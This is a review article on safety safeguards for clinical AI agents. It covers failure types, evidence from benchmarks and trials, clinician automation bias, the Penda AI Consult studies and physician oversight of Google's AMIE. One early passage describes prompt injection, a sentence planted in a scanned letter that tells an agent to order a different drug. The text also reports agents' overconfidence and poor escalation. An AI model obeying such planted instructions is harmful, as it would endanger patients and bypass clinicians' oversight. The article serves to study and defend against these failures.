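# Safety frameworks and safeguards for AI agents in health care

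## What clinical AI agents are, how they fail and how safeguards are tested

A clinical agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a clinical goal, using tools such as the health record or a prescribing service. Most agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and other software connects the model to those tools. Developers are building agents that take medical histories, telephone patients, write to health records and renew prescriptions. Such an agent can change a record or an order before anyone checks its work, so hospitals, developers, professional bodies and regulators have proposed safeguards: review by clinicians, gradual reduction of that review, testing before launch, automated checks, professional guidance and law. There is much less evidence on whether these safeguards protect real patients.

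### How an agent differs from a chatbot or an alert

Hospital software has warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades. Such an alert checks a fixed condition and displays a message, and the doctor decides what to do. A chatbot that answers once is more flexible, but it also only produces text for a person to read. An agent works in a loop. It picks an action, calls a tool, reads the result and changes its plan if needed, then repeats the process until it reaches the goal or a limit on the number of steps.

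*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026), a primer for clinicians, describes how supervising an agent differs from supervising a chatbot. A chatbot's answer comes from one run of the model, and a reader can check it line by line, but an agent's result may come from dozens, hundreds or thousands of runs, most of which the user never sees. The clinician therefore oversees a workflow rather than an answer, sometimes after the workflow has finished.

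Researchers define AI agents differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has any one of four features: repeated steps that build on each other, tools that it calls as needed, memory carried between steps, or several modules that divide the work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of nursing systems, sets a stricter test. The system must take more than one action towards a goal, change course based on what it finds, and respond by using an outside tool, altering its environment or handing over the case. Of the 28 reports in that review, 13 passed, 11 failed and four were unclear, so the choice of definition can cut the number of "agents" in a body of research by about half. Neither definition includes human oversight. Ardic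 (2026) points out in a short review that oversight is a safeguard people add when they deploy an agent, not something the agent can do.

Xu, Li and colleagues grade the oversight of agents on a four-level scale. At level A0, the agent only makes suggestions. At A1, it writes drafts that take effect only after a human signs them (approval before action). At A2, it acts through gates, such as rule checks and explicit permission for risky steps. At A3, it completes a whole task alone while people monitor it, can stop it, and examine its logs afterwards. Retrospective review means that a clinician checks an action after it has taken effect. The survey describes nine areas of use and does not place the typical system in any of them at A3.

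### One medication request and seven types of failure

Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes asks her clinic for more metformin. The kidneys clear this drug, so the right dose depends on how well hers work. An agent handling the request has to read her record, look up the current guidance, decide on a dose, write the order and tell her. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had functions for this kind of work, some for searching laboratory results, notes and medication lists and others for creating orders and messages to patients.

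*Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sorts the failures of such systems into seven types: faulty reasoning, invented facts (hallucination), misuse of tools, loss of memory, uncritical acceptance by humans, hostile or unfamiliar input, and unequal performance across patient groups. All seven can occur in the metformin request.

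Even reading the record is risky, because the agent does not see all of it and has to request each part. It can misuse the search tool by entering the wrong dates, retrieving last year's normal kidney test and missing last week's poor one. It can also lose information from memory, because a model can process only so much text at once and a result it read early on may drop out as notes pile up. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, someone could plant a sentence in a scanned letter telling the agent to order a different drug. Language models do not reliably separate such instructions from ordinary information.

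The agent next looks up the guidance. Many agents use retrieval, meaning that the model looks up documents and bases its answer on them, but the model may still cite a guideline that is outdated or does not exist. The agent then makes a decision, which can be wrong even when all its facts are right. It may find the fall in kidney function and see that the patient recently had a stomach infection, attribute the fall to dehydration, and renew the full dose without asking for a repeat test.

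When the agent writes the order, it may change "twice a day" to "four times a day" or file the order under the wrong patient. A clinician who has to approve the order may miss the mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with clinicians. When the agent finally tells the patient about a new dose, it may explain the dose well in English but badly to a patient who writes in Somali if it was developed mainly on English text.

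Unfamiliar input can arise without an attacker. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of life-threatening reactions to infection. Its alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The model only produces alerts, but an agent with the same weakness could go on to order tests or drugs.

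These failures also compound, because each step starts from the previous step's output. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical systems made of several agents. In that research, agents that rarely invented facts when tested alone did so at rates approaching 14% when linked in a chain, because earlier errors left later agents with gaps to fill.

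Safety engineers have a standard method for working through a list like this one, called failure mode and effects analysis. Before launch, a team goes through the process step by step, scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. The out-of-date kidney test might get 8, 4 and 7, which makes 224, and a clumsily worded message 3, 6 and 3, which makes 54, so the team would fix the search first. The method makes people think about every step, but the scores are judgements, and multiplying them can rank a serious failure the same as a minor one. For example, a failure that might kill somebody could score 10, 1 and 5, which makes 50, the same as a nuisance that scores 2, 5 and 5.

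### Three sums

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, the chance that it gets every step right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five contains an error. For 95% of such tasks to be free of error, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If errors cluster in a few hard cases, or if the agent corrects some of its own mistakes, more tasks will be free of error.

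Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. The tasks took an average of 27 tool calls each, and the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of them. An agent that got about 97% of its calls right would be expected to do about as well, if any wrong call failed the task and errors were independent. The failures were spread over finding data, reasoning and taking action, so there was no single weak point that a developer could fix. The same agent succeeded in all three of three attempts on 28% of tasks, compared with the roughly 10% expected if every attempt at every task had a separate 46% chance of success. It solved some tasks dependably and kept failing others, so running it again is a weak check on its work. The results date from May 2026, and newer models will probably score higher, but this pattern over repeated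 runs is likely to persist.

Independence matters even more when safeguards are stacked. In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents, each layer of defence is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through where the holes line up. If an automated check misses 10% of errors and a clinician misses 30%, together they miss 3%, but only if their misses are independent. The errors that get past the automated check are probably harder to spot than the rest, so the clinician is likely to miss more than 30% of them. If the software and the clinician both rely on the same incomplete medication list, the clinician may catch none of them, and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

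An AI model that supervises an agent can share the agent's blind spots. Kantor warns of this in fleets of agents that run on one underlying model and so go wrong together. Evaluators therefore have to test safeguards together on the same errors, because separate figures for each safeguard cannot establish how well the combination works.

The third sum estimates how high the rate of serious harm could be when a trial saw none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no harm in 300 patients, the true rate may still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 requests a year would seriously harm 1,000 people. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000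 patients with no serious harm. This estimate assumes that staff notice every harm, that later patients resemble those in the trial and that the agent stays the same. If the developer replaces the model, the trial result becomes much less useful.

### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for a safeguard can range from a written argument to years of use. The kinds of evidence below are ordered roughly by how close they are to unsupervised care, starting with the furthest.

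| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | Experts describe a safeguard and argue for it | Whether it works at all |
| Benchmark | The agent does fixed tasks, and graders mark the results | How it copes outside those tasks |
| Simulated patients | The agent deals with actors, or with another AI model playing a patient | Whether real patients behave that way |
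| Past records | The agent works through old cases, with no effect on care | How clinicians and patients would respond to its output |
| Supervised use with real patients | Clinicians check what the agent produces before it takes effect | How it would do without them |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get care involving the agent | Rare harms, and results in other settings |
| Monitored use without prior approval | The agent acts, and people check afterwards | What would have happened without it, unless there is a comparison group |

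The order is not strict. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether care improves, but if clinicians approve every output in both the trial and the clinic, the result reflects the combined performance of clinician and agent. It does not show whether the approval step can be safely removed. Monitored use without approval can help answer that question, though usually with a weaker comparison than a randomised trial provides.

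Benchmark results depend heavily on what the test measures. Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 agent systems on cases built from health records, and the best reached 76.1% accuracy. When graders gave credit only for correct answers reached through a sound investigation, scores dropped by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. Every system was also too ready to give a definite answer when the record was inconclusive. This raises doubts about escalation, the safeguard by which an agent hands unclear, complex or dangerous cases to a human.

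Tests with simulated patients make an agent hold a conversation and deal with missing information, which can greatly reduce its accuracy. *AgentClinic* turned medical exam questions into cases that the agent had to investigate step by step. With an earlier generation of models, accuracy fell in the worst cases to less than a tenth of its original level. Simulation also has gaps. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI models that explain care instructions to patients leaving hospital, with another model playing the patient. It excludes patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, who may well need the most careful explanation, and the simulation has not yet been compared with real conversations. It can reasonably serve its stated purpose as a screening step before tests with real patients.

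"Silent mode" is a useful stage between testing on old records and supervised use. The system runs on live cases, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI models that grade other models' work, recommends this for finding failures before wider deployment. Silent mode tests the system on messy current data at no risk to patients, but it cannot reveal automation bias because the treating clinicians have no output to rely on.

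### What the reviews of 2026 found

Several groups have counted how many studies reached each stage of testing. In the broadest count, Xu, Li and colleagues sorted their 223 studies by setting and found that 103 relied on benchmarks, 38 on simulation and 30 on past records. Only six were closely supervised pilots, and another six were prospective studies, which are planned in advance and follow real patients as the system is used. These figures add up to 183, so at least 40 studies are unaccounted for. The two groups with live use make up about 5% of the 223 studies.

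Xu, Ko and Kvedar graded products and prototypes instead of papers. Their lowest tier, E0, means no peer-reviewed evaluation. E1 covers early tests, E2 prospective studies of the effect on clinical work, and E3 randomised or similar trials with outcomes that matter to patients. Of the 29 agents in their table, 20 are at E0, nine at E1 and none higher. Two of the E1 grades are generous, since the table cites only vendor or press claims for them. The list also mixes diagnostic systems with agents for billing, scheduling and drug discovery.

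Two more reviews used narrower definitions. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, included only systems built around a language model that plan, use tools and correct themselves. They found that most evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories and that few measured safety. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, identified ethical risks and developed governance measures based on them. They describe the measures as a proposal that still needs prospective testing, which places it on the first row of the ladder.

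| Review | Last search | What it counted | Closest to real care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 30 June 2025 | 58 sources | 12 concerned agents in the strict sense |
| Xu, Ko and Kvedar | 15 October 2025 | 29 agents | None above tier E1 |
| Xu, Li and colleagues | 21 October 2025 | 223 studies | 6 pilots and 6 prospective studies |
| Njei and colleagues | 7 December 2025 | 43 studies | Few pilots or real deployments |
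| El Arab and colleagues | 10 September 2026 | 28 reports | 2 studies of agents in live work with nurses |

Research on agents is growing so fast that the reviews' search dates matter. Of the 43 studies that Njei and colleagues included, 36 came out in 2025. Four of the five reviews ended their searches before 2026, so they miss the trials published since. The nursing review searched up to September 2026 and still found only two studies of qualifying agents working with nurses, although it covers one profession and only journal articles in English. It found no study that tested what happens after an AI error, such as who is held responsible or how the patient gets redress.

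The shortage extends to clinical language models in general. *Accountability for large language models in health care* cites a systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises similar results from smaller reviews of agents. One found 20 studies, none of which was a prospective trial at more than one centre, and another found seven systems, one of which had been used with real patients.

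### Sold as autonomous, used under supervision

Evidence at the top of the ladder is thin partly because, until recently, hardly anyone let these systems work alone. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. Companies were marketing agents as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning, but nearly every interviewee said that the systems in use needed continuing human oversight. One called current systems "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant for programming brain implants that cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, though the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

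The interviewees did not agree on what "agentic" meant either. Developers tended to talk about planning, memory and tools, while people closer to patients meant automating a workflow with fixed steps. The researchers argue that this vagueness makes it easier to shift blame. A developer can say the product is just a tool, the hospital can point to what the vendor promised, and the clinician remains liable whether or not they followed its advice.

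Interviews with twenty people, some of them recruited through one another and many of them researchers or students, cannot rule out that an autonomous system existed somewhere in American medicine. The interviews also ended before Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals could have changed the answers. But the answers agree with the survey by Xu, Li and colleagues, which found that high-risk or irreversible actions consistently kept a human approval step. Most of what researchers know about clinical agents used with real patients therefore comes from agents supervised by a clinician, and the value of that knowledge depends on how well the clinician checks the agents' work.

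## Clinicians reviewing AI output: what experiments show

Most safety frameworks for clinical agents rely on a clinician to catch the agent's mistakes. A physician checks the work of Google's diagnostic AI, AMIE, Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals depends on physician review, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. These arrangements are based on the assumption that a competent reviewer will usually notice a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly in simulations, by giving clinicians AI output with known errors and counting how many the clinicians miss.

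Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that clinicians will catch an AI's errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. A clinician with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The review suggests that language models could make the bias worse, because fluent, assured text can seem more reliable than it is, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

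### Draft replies to patients

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages. The software drafts a reply and the clinician edits and sends it, which is a simple form of approval before action.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 messages from fictitious patients, all with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft had a typing error in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

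On average, the 20 doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary of the study for clinicians. Each doctor reviewed four faulty drafts, so about 53 of the 80 replies would have gone out with errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor addressed all four errors.

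Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, many others must have edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital therefore can't treat edits as proof of careful review. The doctors' own impressions were also unreliable. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

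The study is small, and because it used only four errors, the average depends heavily on which four the researchers chose. It also had no comparison group of doctors who answered the same messages without drafts. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis on their own, so the study shows how many errors remain after review but does not show how many of them the AI caused.

### Wrong advice in diagnosis

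One possible safeguard is to teach doctors how these systems fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The researchers randomly split the doctors into two equal groups. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as ordinary reference material. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

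Three assessors scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

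Those averages cover all six cases, but only three of them came with bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the fall on those three was twice the average, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The doctors also did not have to look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen the errors.

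The trial shows that flawed AI advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show whether the training helped. Every group used AI, which leaves open whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review of clinical reasoning describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

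A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have made the same mistake independently, because some cases mislead both people and software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure whether doctors were deferring to the software. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with an AI model playing difficult patients. A diagnostic assistant displayed suggestions during some consultations and ran in the background, hidden from the doctor, during the rest.

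When the assistant's favoured diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference may be due to chance (P = 0.09). The 38.8% figure suggests that much of the agreement with wrong advice would have occurred anyway, because the same cases were hard for both the doctor and the software. In the Swiss cheese model, these shared weaknesses are overlapping holes. The usual remedies for automation bias would not help with them, because the doctor is not deferring to the software.

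In the same study, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the study's listed affiliations. The doctors in the unassisted group could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the assistant.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found a similar mixture of benefit and harm. Accuracy rose from 70.8% without AI to 82.6% with it. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time. Doctors can therefore make more accurate decisions overall with a system whose errors they often miss, as long as the system is right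 often enough. That may satisfy a hospital that wants better decisions on average, but it is less reassuring where the clinician's job is to stop a dangerous action.

### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

In the largest study of clinicians and a language model in this area, the AI checks the clinician's work rather than the reverse. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), conducted with OpenAI at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, shows how clinicians respond to an AI's warnings during real patient visits. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background and warns clinicians about possible errors. It takes no action itself and leaves every decision to the clinician, so it is not a clinical agent as defined here.

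Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. When one of them finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything in response.

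From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave the alerts to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The final count was 57 clinicians with alerts and 49 without, who together saw nearly 40,000 patients. A panel of 108 outside physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. In the main part of the study, diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors 13% less common in the group with alerts.

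These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Those figures imply that diagnostic errors, as judged by the panel, fell from roughly 35% of visits without the tool to 29% with it, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%.

In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than clinicians who did not. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last alert on some part of the record was still red when the visit ended. The software also ran silently for clinicians without alerts, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. At the start, it was 35% to 40% in both groups.

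Penda then started coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and clinicians learned how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% after that month.

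Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during that first month engineers also fixed slow responses and adjusted the alert thresholds, and clinicians had time to get used to the tool. Coaching also didn't work on everyone. The clinicians who left the most visits in red slipped back towards the end of the study.

A warning can help only if the clinician sees it. In one case, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending another check of the child's breathing and oxygen treatment. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because at that early stage the pop-ups did not appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgements.

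The study's main result is encouraging, but several features weaken it. OpenAI paid for the research, took part in the analysis and selected the physician panel. The panel judged written notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement about whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Clinicians with alerts also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without.

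The panel found treatment errors in about 34% of the visits in which the last treatment alert had been green. A clinician who takes a green alert to mean the treatment is safe could overlook errors the machine did not flag, which is the second form of automation bias.

A later randomised trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The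 trial found no safety problem linked to the tool, though it was too small to detect rare harms.

The trial's reviewers rated the notes written with AI Consult as better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Both studies found improvements in what clinicians wrote but no clear improvement in patient outcomes. A modest benefit to patients would be hard to detect because treatment failure was rare and many minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician does.

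The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the reviewers considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The trial team added no incentives to use the tool, so these figures are probably closer to ordinary practice than the results of Penda's coaching campaign.

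Doctors in the simulations accepted too much bad advice, while clinicians in Nairobi ignored a great deal of good advice. The effort each option takes may explain both results. A clinician can send a draft reply with one click but needs minutes to rewrite it. Acknowledging a red alert also takes one click, whereas acting on it may mean examining the patient again or changing a prescription already explained to a parent. Approving an agent's work is likewise quicker than correcting it, so if busy clinicians tend to take the quicker option, their reviews will lean towards approval.

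### A thousand decisions with thirty errors

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 30 of which are wrong, and a clinician must approve each one. The inbox study gives one possible detection rate, 33.4%, the share of faulty drafts the doctors caught. The study of 46 physicians gives another, 64.6%, which is how often physicians with the right answer resisted wrong advice. The table adds two hypothetical reviewers for comparison. It also shows the agreement rate, the share of the agent's decisions that reviewing clinicians say they would also have made, assuming they never object to a correct decision.

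| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Catches 33.4%, as in the inbox study | 10 | 20 | 99.0% |
| Catches 64.6%, as in the study of 46 physicians | 19 | 11 | 98.1% |
| Catches every error | 30 | 0 | 97.0% |

A reviewer who approves every AI output without checking it has a 100% agreement rate. When errors are rare, a careful reviewer's rate is almost as high, so a developer who reports 99% agreement has shown little unless someone has also measured how many errors the reviewers can detect.

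The figure of 11 errors is probably too low. It comes from cases in which the physician already had the right answer, and physicians without AI were right only 70.8% of the time. If they knew the answer that often in the cases the agent got wrong, and caught no errors when they didn't know it, they would catch about 46% of errors and miss 16. The cases the agent gets wrong are likely to be harder than average, which would raise the number missed. The estimate of 11 is also imprecise, because the study's 95% confidence interval for resistance to wrong advice runs from 51.0% to 78.4%. That range alone would put the number of errors reaching patients between 6 and 15.

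Reviewers can also replace correct decisions with wrong ones. When the same physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer more than a third of the time. If a reviewer wrongly changed 1% of the 970 correct decisions, that would introduce about ten errors, as many as doctors would catch at the inbox study's rate.

These rates don't transfer directly to a clinic, partly because errors were far more common in the experiments. The advice was wrong in 4 of 18 cases in the inbox study, 12 of 40 in the main part of the mammogram experiment and 3 of 6 in the Pakistan trial, compared with 3 in 100 here. People become less watchful when a machine is usually right, and Biro and colleagues thought this might already have happened with their mostly sound drafts. A reviewer who meets one error in 33 decisions may do worse than one who meets an error in every four or five. As better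 models make errors rarer, reviewers could become worse at catching those that remain.

Other differences favour the clinic, where a doctor may know the patient, can look things up or phone someone, and will have to answer for the result. A pharmacist or nurse may catch what the doctor misses. Clinicians can also decline the AI's help. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs from 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts offered to them. Errors in unused drafts harm nobody, but an agent that acts on approval is supposed to have most of its output used, so this protection would shrink as the agent improved.

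A little evidence comes from settings closer to practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues ran a randomised trial with real patients and looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. Statistical analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not establish that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

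*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 AI-drafted notes, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. They did much better than the inbox doctors, but this was a single error that a doctor who knew the patient's treatment could easily recognise. Detection probably depends more on the kind of error than on general vigilance. Reviewers can easily spot a false statement about something they know, but a missing diagnosis is harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to check.

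### Remedies for weak review

One randomised trial supports showing clinicians how far to trust each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the design was the same as in the earlier Pakistan trial, but this time both groups received flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests, and a percentage and traffic-light rating for the advice on each case. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging scores from three language models from different families. Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

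The gain is roughly half the loss in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and different comparisons. Because the physicians saw both kinds of information together, it is unclear from the trial which one helped. The researchers also inserted the errors by hand, which may have made them easier for the traffic light to flag. Other models may recognise an inserted error more readily than a mistake they are prone to make themselves. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will turn green beside a wrong answer and may make the physician more confident in it.

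Citations can also help a reader judge an answer, but they can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study of 46 physicians, those who had the right answer resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation and only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also raised physicians' acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. The physicians evidently treated a citation as a sign that the answer was right, and often it was. An agent that attaches a source to every decision could therefore make its rare errors harder to stop. If reviewers stopped only 35% of errors, 20 of the 30 in the worked example would reach patients.

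Making clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's is meant to keep the AI's answer from influencing theirs. The study of 46 physicians is a partial test of this, because it recorded each physician's unaided and final answers. Physicians whose unaided answer was correct still abandoned it about a third of the time. The study did not compare them with physicians who saw the AI's answer first, so forming an opinion first may still help somewhat. But it also requires clinicians to work out each prescription before looking at the agent's version, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

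Planting test errors in routine work would address the problem of rare errors. Airports do something similar when they insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. In a clinic, the system would occasionally show a reviewer a decision with a known mistake, record whether the reviewer caught it, and cancel the decision before it could reach a patient. This would give the hospital a detection rate for its own staff, which it can't get from an agreement rate. The hospital would need to plant a fairly large number of errors, because with 50 errors and a detection rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 46% to 74%. The inbox study and the Pakistan trials used known errors only to measure doctors' performance, so they don't show whether planting errors regularly would keep reviewers alert and improve detection. Planting errors would also add to reviewers'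 work, and a patient could be harmed if the system failed to cancel a planted error.

Giving reviewers fewer decisions to check leaves them more time for each one. Reviewing 1,000 decisions takes about 33 hours at two minutes each and about four hours at 15 seconds each, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to plan for four hours. The New York software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which added to the reading without helping anyone. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected future agents to relieve them of routine administration but to add monitoring and checking. The study did not measure workload.

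Neither the inbox study nor the Pakistan trials varied the number of cases per doctor, so they offer no basis for a specific limit on that number. A hospital could reduce clinicians' workload by sending them only the decisions that the agent marks as uncertain. But clinicians would then not review the agent's confident mistakes, which is a serious gap because the agents in *CliniCARE-Bench* were overconfident.

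## Physician oversight of Google's diagnostic AI, AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system from Google that questions patients by text chat and identifies possible diagnoses. Google's researchers have tested two ways of having a doctor oversee it. In a simulation with actors, AMIE gave no advice, and a doctor had to approve its conclusions before the patient saw them. In a Boston clinic, AMIE told real patients about possible diagnoses during the chat while a doctor watched live, ready to stop it. AMIE diagnosed well in both studies, but there is much less evidence from them about what the supervising doctors added.

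### Taking a history without giving advice

The law in most places reserves diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals, who are accountable for their decisions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the consultation in two, so that the AI collects the history and a doctor later decides what to tell the patient. The paper calls this version g-AMIE, for "guardrailed" AMIE, because it must not give individual medical advice. It defines such advice as any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, and any recommendation of treatment, tests, referral or lifestyle change for that patient.

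When a patient reports pain in the upper abdomen, for example, g-AMIE asks about the pain, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the information gathered so far, which helps it choose the next question. Once it can list possible diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it asks questions that help distinguish between them, such as whether the pain follows fatty meals. It then gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

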